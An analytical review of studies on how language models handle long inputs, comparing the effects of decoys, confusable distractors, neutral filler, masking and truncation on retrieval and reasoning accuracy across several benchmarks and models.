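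Jain and Velingker then added eight decoys, either scattered through the list or all placed close to the correct run. Each decoy is as long as the correct run and also in alphabetical order, except that two neighbouring words in the middle are swapped. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three models at a high reasoning setting, which lets a model write out intermediate steps before it answers.

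| List and decoys | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random strings, no decoys | 97 | 62 | 43 |
| Random strings, scattered decoys | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Random strings, decoys near the answer | 98 | 70 | 64 |
| Real documents, no decoys | 61 | 36 | 6 |
| Real documents, scattered decoys | 49 | 36 | 11 |
| Real documents, decoys near the answer | 93 | 68 | 56 |

Eight scattered decoys made all three models fail almost every question about random strings. In real documents, only Opus 4.6 lost accuracy, and chance could explain much of its 12-point drop because each version had only 100 questions. Length cannot explain this difference, because the real documents could be longer than the synthetic lists. Jain and Velingker did not vary the length within either version, so their results don't show whether decoys do more harm as a list grows.

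Accuracy was higher with decoys near the answer than with no decoys. Jain and Velingker suggest that a cluster of nearly sorted words forms a distinctive region, which the model can find quickly and then examine closely. If so, a near-copy can help when it is beside the evidence and the model compares the two carefully.

The collapse in the synthetic lists is harder to explain. Five random words have a 1 in 60 chance of being in alphabetical order except for one swapped pair in the middle. The test usually uses a list of 26,000 random words, which should contain more than 400 such sequences before any decoys are added. Adding eight raises the total by only about 2%, yet Opus 4.6's score fell from 97% to 1%. Perhaps the inserted sequences differ from the accidental ones in a way that makes the models more likely to choose them. Until the cause is known, it would be unwise to use the collapse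 to estimate how much eight similar sentences would affect a search for a fact.

Most of the failures also came from models reaching their output limit of 16,000 tokens, which included their reasoning, before they answered, rather than from wrong answers. Jain and Velingker could read the full reasoning only for open models. Some of these copied out large parts of the list, while others reached the right place but then became uncertain and kept repeating the same line. With a limit of 128,000 tokens, GPT-5.4 found 92% of the runs in synthetic lists without decoys, up from 62%. Higher limits also improved accuracy on the harder versions, but it remained lower there. For these models, near-copies seem to have caused failures less by producing false answers than by using up the tokens available for the search.

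A second kind of near miss had a similar effect. In this task, the model has to list every run of five words in which each word meets its own condition, such as containing certain letters. Jain and Velingker changed a quarter of the words in the list so that each met one of the conditions, but still only one run met all five. This time the model had to rule out thousands of partial matches. Accuracy fell from 99% to 7% for Opus 4.6, from 93% to 5% for GPT-5.4 and from 59% to 1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

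### Picking one of eight replies

Developers mostly report a different test, multi-round coreference resolution (MRCR), which Google researchers introduced in 2024 with Gemini 1.5. OpenAI-MRCR is a later version in which a model has to reproduce one particular poem out of several about tapirs.

The other poems about tapirs are unusual distractors. Each is a proper reply to the same request, and only its place in the conversation makes it wrong, so the model has to find all the poems about tapirs and keep track of their order. If it found them all but lost the order, it would have to guess, and would be right half the time with two poems and one time in eight with eight.

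By early 2026 the version with eight had become the standard. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all use it as their main measure of performance on long inputs. It also warns against comparing scores from different sources, partly because OpenAI runs its models at a very high reasoning setting.

Secondary reports often ignore this. For instance, besthub.dev's *Opus 4.6 Unlocks Full 1M‑Token Context* lists a score of 65.1% for Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 alongside 25.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the Gemini score comes from an independent testing site. It also gives GPT-5.4 a score of 36.6% at a million tokens, then describes the same figure as an average for inputs of 128,000 to 256,000 tokens. The models may have differed, but such a list cannot show by how much.

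It is safer to compare scores within one source. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gave scores for GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor on the version of the test with eight identical requests.

| Length of input | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 256,000–512,000 tokens | 91.5% | 100.0% |
| 512,000–1 million tokens | 73.8% | 96.3% |

GPT-5.6 Sol lost almost 18 points between the two ranges, while GPT-6 Astra lost less than four. These drops are based on each model's best scores at any reasoning setting, so accuracy may be lower at faster, cheaper settings. OpenAI left the cells for Claude and Gemini models blank, so the table does not show whether those models have made the same progress.

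GPT-6 Astra's scores show that language models do not inevitably confuse similar passages in very long inputs. The scores do not measure how much the similar passages still lower accuracy, because MRCR has no version in which the request occurs only once. A perfect score also leaves no room to measure further improvement. The plain needle test reached this limit in 2024 and 2025, and harder tests then exposed weaknesses it had missed. A tester could make MRCR harder by adding more identical requests or by asking a question that depends on several of the replies.

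### Which differences between models persist

In *Context Rot*, models from different companies tended to fail in different ways. When distractors were present, Claude models gave the fewest answers taken from the wrong sentence, and Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 often replied that they could find no answer. GPT models gave the most wrong answers, often confidently. Claude models also had the largest performance gap between the full chat history and the short extract, mainly because they abstained on questions that the history did answer.

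A later comparison found slight signs of the same difference, although it added no distractors. In *Not All Needles Are Found*, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) inserted invented facts about the characters into Honoré de Balzac's *La Comédie humaine*, a long series of novels and stories. Four models then answered 30 questions, some about facts stated in the text and some that required an inference. The tests covered ten input lengths, up to each model's full context window, and ten positions.

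| Model | Context window | Stated facts, all lengths | Stated facts, full window | Inferences, full window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,000,000 | 98.4% | 99.0% | 98.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 128,000 | 99.4% | 99.0% | 92.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 272,000 | 96.4% | 89.0% | 88.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 175,000 | 78.7% | 68.0% | 48.0% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash did better with a million tokens than Claude Haiku 4.5 did with 175,000, so the size of a context window is a poor guide to how well a model uses it. A Google paper, *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit*, also found that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer simple questions about facts at any position, even when the input nearly filled its window. In Balzac, position affected the accuracy of the two weaker models. Claude Haiku 4.5 made correct inferences only about half the time when the facts were in the middle, and GPT-5 mini's accuracy on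 stated facts dropped to about 80% at the exact midpoint.

The shorter and longer inputs differ in more than length, which complicates the comparison. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili made the shorter inputs by having the text summarized, so a short input contains a condensed version of the story and a long one contains more of the original prose. The filler also concerns the same fictional world as the inserted facts, so it is not neutral.

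In another experiment, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili scattered ten facts through a full context window in nine patterns. GPT-5 mini found all ten when they were mostly near the beginning and end, and none when they clustered around the middle. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili calculate that a difference this large would occur by chance about once in 100,000 times, but they treat the ten answers as independent. All ten came from a single text, so one lapse could have caused all ten failures. They attribute the result to the difficulty of combining scattered facts. Poor retrieval from the middle of the input would explain the GPT-5 mini figures more simply, but not why Claude Haiku 4.5 made few correct inferences even when the facts were near the two ends.

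They also measured how often models avoided inventing answers. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-5 mini scored lowest at 74%, while the other three scored between 83% and 87%. This fits the earlier finding that GPT models tend to answer when they should abstain. An instruction to say "I don't know" when the text contains no answer raised GPT-5 mini's score to 90%, but it also made the model reject facts that were in the text. With a full context window, the instruction lowered its accuracy on stated facts from 89% to 72% and on inferences from 88% to 68%. The same instruction changed Claude Haiku 4.5's scores by about one point at most.

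In 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 still tended to refuse rather than give a wrong answer. On the easiest task in PredicateLongBench, which had no decoys, it answered correctly 87% of the time and refused in all the remaining cases. Jain and Velingker also reran five questions on which it had run out of tokens, with four times the token limit. On some it ran out again, and on others it wrote 50,000 to 60,000 tokens and then refused.

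But by then, some models from other companies also gave up too soon. Tran and Saparov added an option to multiple-choice questions about citation chains, saying that none of the papers was reachable, which was always false. Accuracy fell from 68% to 14% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 72% to 15% for Qwen3.5-35B. Both models chose the new option in more than 80 of 100 cases and wrote about half as much reasoning as before. Gemini 3.8 Flash's accuracy stayed at 97%.

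Companies can't be ranked consistently by accuracy either. Opus 4.6 had the best score on nine of the twelve PredicateLongBench tasks, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 came last in the Balzac test. Gemini 3.1 Pro did poorly on word lists, but Gemini 3.8 Flash was the most accurate model on long chains of citations, and the older Gemini 2.5 Flash was among the most accurate on Balzac. Differences in size, generation and task seem to matter more than which company made the model. None of these later tests repeats Chroma's handwritten distractors with a 2026 model, so it is still unknown whether the newest Claude and GPT models differ in how they respond to those distractors.

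## Experiments that keep length fixed and vary the number of misleading passages

Longer inputs usually contain more misleading text, so either the length or the misleading text could cause a fall in accuracy. Experimenters can separate the two by replacing filler with distractors of the same length. The total length stays constant, so any consistent change in accuracy must come from the content. Repeating the swap at several input lengths also shows whether the same distractors do more harm in longer inputs. The size of the loss still depends on the filler that the distractors replace.

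Levy, Mazor and colleagues (2025) used an early version of this design in *More Documents, Same Length*. Each of their multi-hop questions came with 20 Wikipedia paragraphs, two to four of which contained the evidence. They removed some distractors and lengthened the remaining paragraphs with text from the same Wikipedia pages. Most models scored 5% to 10% higher with fewer documents, although Qwen2's scores hardly changed. When the distractors were random paragraphs, the larger models did better with more documents, so the number of documents alone did not explain the lower scores. However, the added text was also distracting, so the experiment compares many short distractors with a few long ones.

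*A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models* (2025) tests models on invented biographies. The researchers kept the input length fixed and varied the share of other people's biographies that also included the attribute in the question, such as age. Accuracy fell as that share rose, and it fell more when the model had to calculate an age difference than when it only had to look up a fact.

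### Related passages in inputs of up to 128,000 tokens

Gao, Chen and Huang (ICML, 2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, measured the decline at 12 shares of distractors, from 0% to 100%. They took questions from four public sets: Natural Questions, TriviaQA, PopQA and the multi-hop HotpotQA. Each input contained the evidence and enough other passages to reach one of six lengths between 4,000 and 128,000 tokens. They tested 200 questions for every combination of question set, length and share.

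The other passages were each 100 to 150 tokens long and came from three sources:

- a short text about green grass and blue sky, repeated over and over
- random passages from Wikipedia
- Wikipedia passages that a keyword search returned for the question, but that did not contain the answer

Gao and colleagues call the search results hard distractors. These passages are on the same topic but were not written to imitate the evidence, so most are less confusing than the sentences in LV-Eval or *Context Rot*. GPT-4o-mini checked the passages and removed any that gave the answer. It also graded the models' replies, and a hand check of 400 grades found 17 correct replies that it had marked wrong.

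The table gives the percentage of correct answers on Natural Questions at 128,000 tokens, as related passages replaced the repeated text.

| Model | 0% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 40% | 100% | Drop ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 55.5 | 35.0 | 30.0 | 29.0 | 29.5 | 23.0 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.0 | 85.5 | 76.0 | 72.5 | 66.0 | 62.0 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.0 | 69.0 | 42.5 | 45.5 | 41.0 | 32.5 | 0.63 |
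| Qwen3-Next-80B | 91.5 | 88.0 | 87.0 | 84.5 | 82.0 | 77.5 | 0.50 |

The drop ratio in the last column is the part of the total loss that occurs within the first 10% of related passages:

drop ratio = (accuracy at 0% − accuracy at 10%) / (accuracy at 0% − accuracy at 100%).

If every related passage reduced accuracy by the same amount, the ratio would be 0.1. The paper's text gives a ratio of 0.58 for Qwen2.5-7B, meaning that 58% of the loss in accuracy came from the first tenth of the passages. The accuracies in the appendix instead give (68.0 − 45.5) / (68.0 − 32.5), or 0.63, while 0.58 is the ratio for Llama-3.1-8B. Both ratios are far above 0.1, so the discrepancy does not affect the conclusion.

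The same holds for all four models on all four question sets at this length when the filler is the repeated text. The lowest ratio is 0.22, for Qwen3-Next-80B on PopQA, where accuracy fell from 98% to 94% and then to 80%. The strongest model's decline on PopQA and TriviaQA was therefore more gradual than the title suggests. Gao and colleagues attribute the general shape of the decline to how models divide their attention among passages.

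The "first drop" is also larger than it sounds. An input of 128,000 tokens holds about a thousand passages of this size, so 10% is about a hundred related passages and even 1% is about ten. The curves at this length therefore cannot show the effect of adding only one or two.

### Where the pattern fails

In the shortest inputs, the early drop is often small or absent. At 4,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B scored 89.0% on Natural Questions without related passages, 89.5% when they made up a tenth of the passages, and 82.5% when they made up all of them. On PopQA, it scored 96%, 96% and 89% for the same three mixes. These inputs contain only about 30 passages, so a tenth is about three.

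The pattern also fails for two models on HotpotQA at 128,000 tokens when the filler is random Wikipedia passages. Qwen3-Next-80B scored 69.0% with only random passages and 69.5% with only related passages, while Llama-3.1-8B scored 49.0% and 48.0%. The drop ratio divides by the total loss, which is close to zero here, so the resulting values of −4 for Qwen3-Next-80B and 5.5 for Llama-3.1-8B are meaningless.

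For these two models, the random passages had probably already caused most of the drop in accuracy. With the repeated text as filler, Qwen3-Next-80B scored 90.0% and Llama-3.1-8B scored 70.0%, both about 21 points higher than with random passages. Any real passage stands out among copies of the same few words about grass and sky, but when the filler is a thousand Wikipedia passages, the model has to work out which ones bear on the question. Related passages made that hardly any harder for these two models than random ones did. The other two models still scored 5.5 and 8 points lower with related passages than with random ones, and at 16,000 tokens all four scored between 9.5 and 15.5 points lower.

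Sampling error also affects the ratio. With 200 questions, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about seven points, which is larger than the entire decline in some settings. The baseline of 91.0% for Qwen2.5-7B on PopQA with random passages at 128,000 tokens is probably a misprint, because the model scored 74.5% at half that length and 41.0% once 1% of the passages were related.

In *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*, Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of removing distractors rather than adding them. They gave two small models a passage with the answer and 19 others that a search had ranked highly. They then replaced 15 of the 19 with low-ranked passages of the same length. Phi-2 answered 52.5% of questions correctly with the evidence alone and 24.5% with the 19 distractors. The replacement raised its score only to 30.5%. Qwen2.5-1.5B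 improved less, from 22.0% to 26.5%, and that gain could be due to chance.

Such a small recovery is consistent with a steep initial decline, since four strong distractors remained. But the low-ranked passages may also have done harm, because the input was much shorter with the evidence alone. When Repantis and colleagues added distractors one group at a time and let the input grow, the decline was gradual, with Qwen2.5-1.5B falling from 31% with no distractors to 24% with 79. *UTILMEM* (2026), a benchmark for chat histories, also lengthens the input as it adds distractors, but most of the damage came from roughly the first ten added sessions. The early drop is common, but its size depends on the passages, the filler and the model.

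### The same number of passages in a longer input

When the length is fixed, adding distractors raises both their number and their share of the text, so a single curve cannot show which one matters. Comparing Gao and colleagues' results across lengths can help, because related passages take up 12,800 tokens both at 80% of a 16,000-token input and at 10% of a 128,000-token input. The table gives the average loss of accuracy over the four question sets, calculated from the paper's accuracies, relative to an input of the same length with only the repeated text.

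| Model | Loss at 16,000 tokens, 80% related | Loss at 128,000 tokens, 10% related |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 36.6 points | 25.8 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4 points | 15.8 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.8 points | 33.8 points |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 7.6 points | 7.3 points |

If the harm depended mainly on the share, the losses should be much larger at 80% than at 10%. Only the smallest model shows a clear difference in that direction. For Qwen3-Next-80B, about a hundred related passages caused the same loss in both inputs, although one input was eight times as long. This model behaves much like the first imaginary model in the opening section, which was affected by the number of distractors but not by length.

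Qwen2.5-7B lost nearly twice as much in the longer input. A fixed number of distractors therefore did more harm to this model as neutral filler was added, as Hong and colleagues reported in *Context Rot*. This may be partly because Qwen2.5-7B was trained on texts of up to about 32,000 tokens, and the longer input was well beyond that range. Length seems to make distractors more harmful for some models but not others, which could explain some of the disagreement between earlier studies.

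### Statements that differ only in a number

Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, used much shorter inputs and misleading sentences that copied the evidence much more closely. They hid a sentence with a secret code among other sentences and asked Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, for the code. In one experiment, they kept the number of other sentences at 50 and varied how many were decoys, which were worded exactly like the sentence with the code but had a different number.

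One decoy (a confusable statement) reduced accuracy from 100% to 67%, and two reduced it to 33%. With five to 35 decoys, accuracy stayed between 7% and 13%. Ghaffari and colleagues conclude that a few decoys cause most of the drop in accuracy and that further ones add little.

The protocol supports a simpler explanation, which is that the question has no single right answer. The decoys have the same wording as the evidence, and the question asks only for the code, so nothing in the input identifies which code is scored as correct. The decoys are therefore rival values, as defined earlier. Even a perfect reader who had to name one code could only guess, and with *k* decoys would be scored correct with probability 1/(*k* + 1).

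| Decoys among 50 sentences | Gemma-3-4B | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 67% | 50% |
| 2 | 33% | 33% |
| 3 | 40% | 25% |
| 5 | 7% | 17% |
| 10 | 13% | 9% |
| 20 | 7% | 5% |
| 35 | 7% | 3% |
| 50 | 0% | 2% |

Each of the model's scores comes from only 15 trials, so one answer changes a score by almost seven percentage points, and none of the scores with decoys differs clearly from guessing. The curve falls steeply and then flattens because the chance of guessing correctly, 1/(*k* + 1), does, and the same shape would appear however well a model read the text. Some replies counted as failures listed several codes or expressed doubt, which is a reasonable response to contradictory statements.

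In a related test, the same researchers filled the input with true but confusing statements about other codes, such as a "backup code", in the same numeric format. Accuracy remained at 100% with 20, 50 and 100 of these statements. When the sentences were instead identical to the evidence except for the number, accuracy was between 0% and 7%. Using a different label removed the effect, at least in inputs of up to about 1,500 tokens.

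Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, found the same contrast with far more trials. One statement gives the correct secret code for a noun, such as the river, and other statements give codes for other nouns or a rival code for the same noun. Liu measured the loss in nats, the natural logarithm of the factor by which the probability of the right answer falls. For Qwen2.5-1.5B at a fixed 2,048 tokens, the average loss was 0.03 nats with no rival code, 1.37 with one and 2.24 with two, then rose more slowly to 3.45 with six or more. One rival code therefore cut the probability of the right answer to roughly a quarter of its original value. Statements about other nouns made almost no difference.

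Here, too, nothing identifies the right code for the river, so some loss is inevitable. Dividing the probability equally between two codes would give a loss of 0.69 nats. A model that puts most of the probability on one of them has a higher loss on average, because its loss is large whenever that code is wrong. The excess over 0.69 is therefore not evidence that the model misread the text.

### Three hundred records with different names

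Ghaffari and colleagues also ran a fixed-length test in which the question does have a right answer. The input holds 300 records, about 20,000 tokens, and a typical question is what Stannis Baratheon's castle is called. The model has to give the answer and the number of the record that contains it. The other 299 records belong to one of four kinds. The table shows the accuracy with each kind, followed by the number of usable replies.

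| The other 299 records | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Notes on unrelated objects | 100% (51) | 100% (60) |
| Other kinds of facts about the same fictional world | 100% (36) | 100% (60) |
| Castles of characters with different names | 88.9% (36) | 96.7% (60) |
| Castles of characters with the same surname | 100% (32) | 98.3% (60) |

Hundreds of confusing facts in exactly the same format as the evidence caused four errors in 36 replies from Claude and two in 60 from GPT-4.1. Only Claude's drop in accuracy was statistically significant. More than a third of the calls to Claude failed, mostly because of rate limits and timeouts, and the questions in the successful calls may have been easier than the rest. The third model, Gemma 3 12B, scored about 85% with different names and 89% with the same surname, but only 72 of its 1,840 calls succeeded.

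Surprisingly, shared surnames did less harm than different names. Ghaffari and colleagues suggest that the first name was still a sufficient cue. There were so few errors that the difference could also be due to chance, and the researchers did not test it. The characters come from famous books, so a model might know the castle without reading the record. Requiring the model to cite a record partly guards against this, and GPT-4.1 cited the correct one every time, even when its answer was wrong.

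In another experiment, Ghaffari and colleagues varied the length. They hid a fact and several similarly phrased decoys in text from a novel and asked GPT-4o for the fact's value. It was right in all ten trials with 100 surrounding sentences, and in eight of ten at each of 300, 500 and 1,000 sentences. Every wrong answer was a decoy's value. Unlike Gemma, GPT-4o was right far too often to have been guessing among several values, so the surrounding story must usually have helped it identify the right one.

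The researchers fitted a curve that falls steeply and levels off at 78%. But the whole decline is two errors per ten trials, and a model with the same error rate at every length could easily produce these results. Even if the decline is real, the number of decoys may not be the cause, because the passage also grew from roughly 2,000 tokens to 20,000.

### What one or two inserted facts can reveal

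The curves from *The First Drop of Ink* and *Context Poisoning* have similar shapes, but the misleading passages differ in kind. Gao and colleagues used related passages that leave the question answerable, and at 128,000 tokens the steep part of their curve covers about a hundred passages. The steep part covers five in the curve from Ghaffari and colleagues, whose decoys make the question unanswerable.

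In Gao and colleagues' shortest inputs, which are 4,000 tokens long, 1% probably means a single related passage among about 30. With the repeated text as filler, that passage lowered accuracy by about two points on average across the four models and four question sets, and by seven at most. By comparison, one decoy among 50 sentences lowered Gemma-3-4B's score by 33 points.

This matters for LV-Eval and *Context Rot*, which insert only a few confusing facts. These facts fall between the two extremes because they imitate the evidence closely but contain a detail that rules them out. If the first few such facts do most of the harm, a small number is enough to reveal a weakness. But a model that loses ten points to two confusing facts would probably lose fewer than 50 to ten of them.

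When each fact lowers the score by only a few points, a test with a hundred questions will often miss the effect. It can also miss a larger effect if the filler is already confusing, because adding more confusing facts then barely changes the score. This may have happened with LV-Eval's hotpotwikiqa. Similarly, on HotpotQA at 128,000 tokens, related passages barely lowered the scores of two of Gao and colleagues' four models when the filler was random Wikipedia text.

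A more informative test would use the same questions with zero, one, two, four, eight and more confusing facts, at each of several fixed lengths and with filler that does little harm by itself. Each confusing fact would need a detail that rules it out. The designer could check this by giving people the evidence and the confusing facts without the filler. If people could not pick the right statement, the model's score would reflect luck.

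## Whether length does harm by itself

Misleading passages lower accuracy even when the input stays the same length. It is less clear whether a longer input lowers accuracy when none of the added text is misleading. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) concluded that it does in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. A year later, Liu replied that neutral text barely lowers accuracy. Liu's models had to look up a code, while the models in the earlier study had to calculate, write programs or answer exam questions. The two sides also disagree about what counts as harmless filler.

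### Failures despite exact recall

A wrong answer about a long text may mean only that the model missed the evidence, so Du and colleagues made the evidence as easy to find as they could. They took short problems from four tests, split each into evidence and a question, and inserted up to 30,000 tokens of filler between the two.

- In VarSum, the evidence gives the values of 50 variables, and the question asks for the sum of three of them.
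- GSM8K consists of school maths problems, and the evidence included some worked steps.
- MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions, with the answer options placed after the filler.
- In HumanEval, the model writes a short program from a description.

In a separate run, two open models had to copy out the evidence and the question, and any difference from the original counted as a failure. With 30,000 tokens of Paul Graham's essays as filler, Llama-3.1-8B copied 97% of the MMLU problems exactly, the same share as without filler. But its accuracy on MMLU fell from 63% to 39%, so it could copy most of the problems it no longer answered correctly.

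Mistral-7B had weaker recall, copying only 68.5% of the MMLU problems at that length, which is close to the limit of its 32,000-token window. Copying was also tested separately from answering, and a model that can copy a passage when told to may still overlook part of it when answering.

To reduce distraction, Du and colleagues then replaced the essays with blank spaces, first between the evidence and the question and then in front of both. Finally, they masked the filler so that the model could attend only to the evidence and the question, although the hidden tokens still counted toward its position numbers. The table gives the points lost with 30,000 tokens of each filler. Its starting scores come from the essay runs, and those in the other runs differ by up to six points.

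| Model and test | Score without filler | Essays | Spaces between | Spaces in front | Hidden filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, VarSum | 96.0 | 85.0 | 48.0 | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| Llama, GSM8K | 87.8 | 12.3 | 7.0 | 7.1 | 19.6 |
| Llama, MMLU | 63.2 | 24.2 | 20.2 | 19.4 | 21.1 |
| Llama, HumanEval | 57.3 | 47.6 | 31.7 | 18.3 | 50.0 |
| Mistral, VarSum | 68.0 | 66.0 | 28.0 | 17.0 | 34.0 |
| Mistral, GSM8K | 70.6 | 34.2 | 30.0 | 7.9 | 15.1 |
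| Mistral, MMLU | 54.1 | 20.3 | 14.0 | 10.1 | 11.8 |
| Mistral, HumanEval | 34.8 | 34.8 | 11.0 | 9.8 | 7.9 |

Every kind of filler lowered every score, and the smallest loss with hidden filler was 7.9 points. Essays lowered scores more than spaces did in all eight rows, so part of the loss came from what the essays contained. Distance also mattered, because Llama's loss on VarSum fell from 48 points to 20 when the spaces came before the evidence instead of after it.

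Some of the errors look like failures of reasoning. In one example, the prompt gave x1 = 100, x2 = x1 and x3 = x2 + 46, followed by 25,000 spaces. The model wrote that x2 equals 100, then replied that it could not work out x3 because it did not have the value of x2.

Larger commercial models did much better. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and a Claude Sonnet model took the same tests with spaces between the evidence and the question. At 30,000 tokens, Gemini's GSM8K score rose six points, and no score fell more than seven points except Claude's on MMLU, which dropped from 82% to 15%. Guessing among four options would give about 25%, so many of Claude's replies probably did not name an option. Du and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so small differences in these results are unreliable.

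### What hidden text and blank spaces measure

Liu repeated the masking experiment and added a control that the original lacked, in which the same filler stayed visible. The task was again to find the secret code for a noun, in texts of up to 32,000 tokens. Losses are in nats, so 0 means the added text changed nothing and 0.69 means it halved the probability of the right code. The table gives median losses for Qwen2.5-1.5B at 32,000 tokens.

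| Text around the evidence | Loss | Share of the original probability left |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers, visible | 0.004 nats | 99.6% |
| Random numbers, hidden | 1.20 nats | 30% |
| Statements in the same form as the evidence | 4.76 nats | 0.9% |

Accuracy stayed between 96% and 100% with visible filler, but hiding the numbers lowered it to 93% at 8,000 tokens and 52% at 32,000. Visible numbers make the input just as long, so length alone doesn't explain the loss.

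Liu attributes the damage to gaps in position. Each token a model reads has a position number, and in ordinary text these numbers are consecutive. With 30,000 hidden tokens, the evidence might end at position 100 and the question begin at position 30,101, with nothing readable in between. Training does not include such gaps, so models may handle them badly for reasons unrelated to long texts. The harm varies between models, and Qwen2.5-0.5B lost only 0.1 to 0.4 nats.

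The earlier results partly fit this explanation. Llama-3.1-8B's performance dropped more with masked filler than with the same number of visible spaces on all four tests, which would be odd if masking only removed the remaining distraction. Mistral's results were mixed.

Blank spaces are also a poor control. Du and colleagues chose them because they carry little information, but they hurt Qwen2.5-1.5B far more than ordinary text did. On MMLU, the model scored 59.1% without filler, 57.5% with about 4,000 tokens of visible neutral text, and 36.0% with the same amount of blank space. Long runs of spaces may be so unusual that they disrupt a model apart from any effect of length.

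Liu accepts that some forms of length do harm, as the result with spaces shows, and that length may still impair reasoning. The masking result on MMLU held up in two other models, which lost between 11 and 18 points with 30,000 masked tokens. Visible neutral text was not tested on MMLU beyond 4,000 tokens, so the gap in positions may not explain the whole loss.

The evidence that length alone is harmless is also limited. Only Qwen2.5-1.5B was tested on neutral text of up to 32,000 tokens. Three of the other four models showed almost no loss at up to 4,000 tokens, but OLMo-2-1B lost 0.57 nats at 2,000 tokens, which is a drop of over 40% from the original probability.

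### How much of the competition is guesswork

The loss of 4.76 nats from competing statements is weaker evidence than it seems that content matters more than length. Liu filled these texts with codes for nouns drawn at random from a list of 51, so the noun in the question often came up again with a different code. These repeats are rival values, because there is no rule for deciding which code is right. At 32,000 tokens, the average text contained about 50 of them.

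With *k* rival codes, the lowest possible average loss is therefore ln(*k* + 1) nats, which a model gets by splitting probability evenly among all *k* + 1 codes. The table compares this minimum, calculated for this report, with Qwen2.5-1.5B's losses. All rows except the last are for texts of about 2,000 tokens.

| Rival codes | Loss from an even split | Observed loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
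| 1 | 0.69 | 1.37 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 1.10 | 2.24 | 1.14 |
| 3 | 1.39 | 2.48 | 1.09 |
| 4 | 1.61 | 2.71 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 1.79 | 3.26 | 1.47 |
| About 50 (32,000 tokens) | 3.94 | 4.76 | 0.82 |

Ambiguity accounts for half of the loss with one rival and about five-sixths of it with fifty, where the remaining loss is 0.8 nats. The last row is approximate because it compares a median loss with an average number of rivals.

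The rest of the loss need not come from misreading either, because a model that arbitrarily favours one code has a higher average loss than one that splits its probability evenly. With one rival code, putting 93% of the probability on one code and 7% on the other would give an average loss of 1.37 nats, which matches the observed figure.

Ambiguity also explains most of the growth with length, because the longer texts contained more contradictory answers. At 8,000 tokens, a text would contain about 13 rival codes, and an even split among the codes would account for 2.6 of the 2.82 nats the model lost.

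Confusing facts about other nouns did little harm when no rival was present. They worsened the five models' scores by 0.02 to 0.34 nats, and accuracy was at least 97%. However, every text of 4,000 tokens or more that contained these facts also contained at least one rival, so the experiment cannot show what the facts do on their own in long inputs. This does not affect the result for neutral filler, because those texts had no rivals.

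### Taking text out

Shortening a long input is another way to test the effect of length. Gao and colleagues began with about 131,000 tokens and removed about 20,000 at a time until 27,000 were left. In one series, they started with 80% related passages and 20% random Wikipedia passages, and removed only related ones. In the other, they reversed the starting proportions and removed only random ones.

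Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B improved by nearly the same amount in both series until the input had shrunk to 47,000 tokens. Removing related passages was clearly better only at the last step, when they made up 3% of the text. This agrees with the same researchers' finding that performance fell steeply at first when they added related passages to an input of fixed length.

The series that lost only random passages gives better evidence about length. Its related passages stayed at about 26,000 tokens throughout, so the improvement must have come from removing unrelated text. Some of that text may still have been mildly distracting, since it came from real encyclopedia passages.

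Gao and colleagues also removed related and unrelated passages in proportion, keeping the related share at 20%, 50% or 80%. Accuracy rose as the input shrank, and they describe this as the pure effect of length. But the number of related passages also fell by about four-fifths, so accuracy would also have risen if it depended on the number of distractors and not on length.

The earlier comparison avoids this problem because both inputs contain 12,800 tokens of related passages and the longer one adds only neutral filler. The accuracies are averages over the four question sets, calculated from the paper's results.

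| Model | 128,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4% | 28.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5% | 78.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.1% | 63.9% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 87.5% | 87.1% |

The shorter input helped two of the four models, the same two used in the removal experiments. Removing 112,000 tokens of filler did not help Qwen3-Next-80B, the strongest of the four. This suggests that the benefit may not extend to better models.

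Shortening an input can also remove the evidence needed for the answer. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (Arjmandi, 2026) compared two ways of reducing an input to a quarter of its length. One removes the middle, whatever it contains, and the other removes only text that the answer does not depend on. The table gives the scores on BABILong, a test that scatters simple statements about people, rooms and objects through prose from books.

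| Model | Full text | Middle removed | Only filler removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20% | 6% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 16% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72% | 28% | 73% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93% | 31% | 95% |

After the middle was cut, fewer than 1% of the texts still had all their factual statements. An experimenter who shortened inputs this way might conclude that models need long contexts, when the cut had removed the answer.

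The other cut removed only neutral filler and kept every statement about the people and rooms, including those irrelevant to the question. Haiku and Sonnet improved by 8 and 10 points, while the two stronger models hardly changed. The inputs were fairly short (a median of about 7,000 tokens), and a quarter of them had no filler to remove. The gains might have been larger with longer texts.

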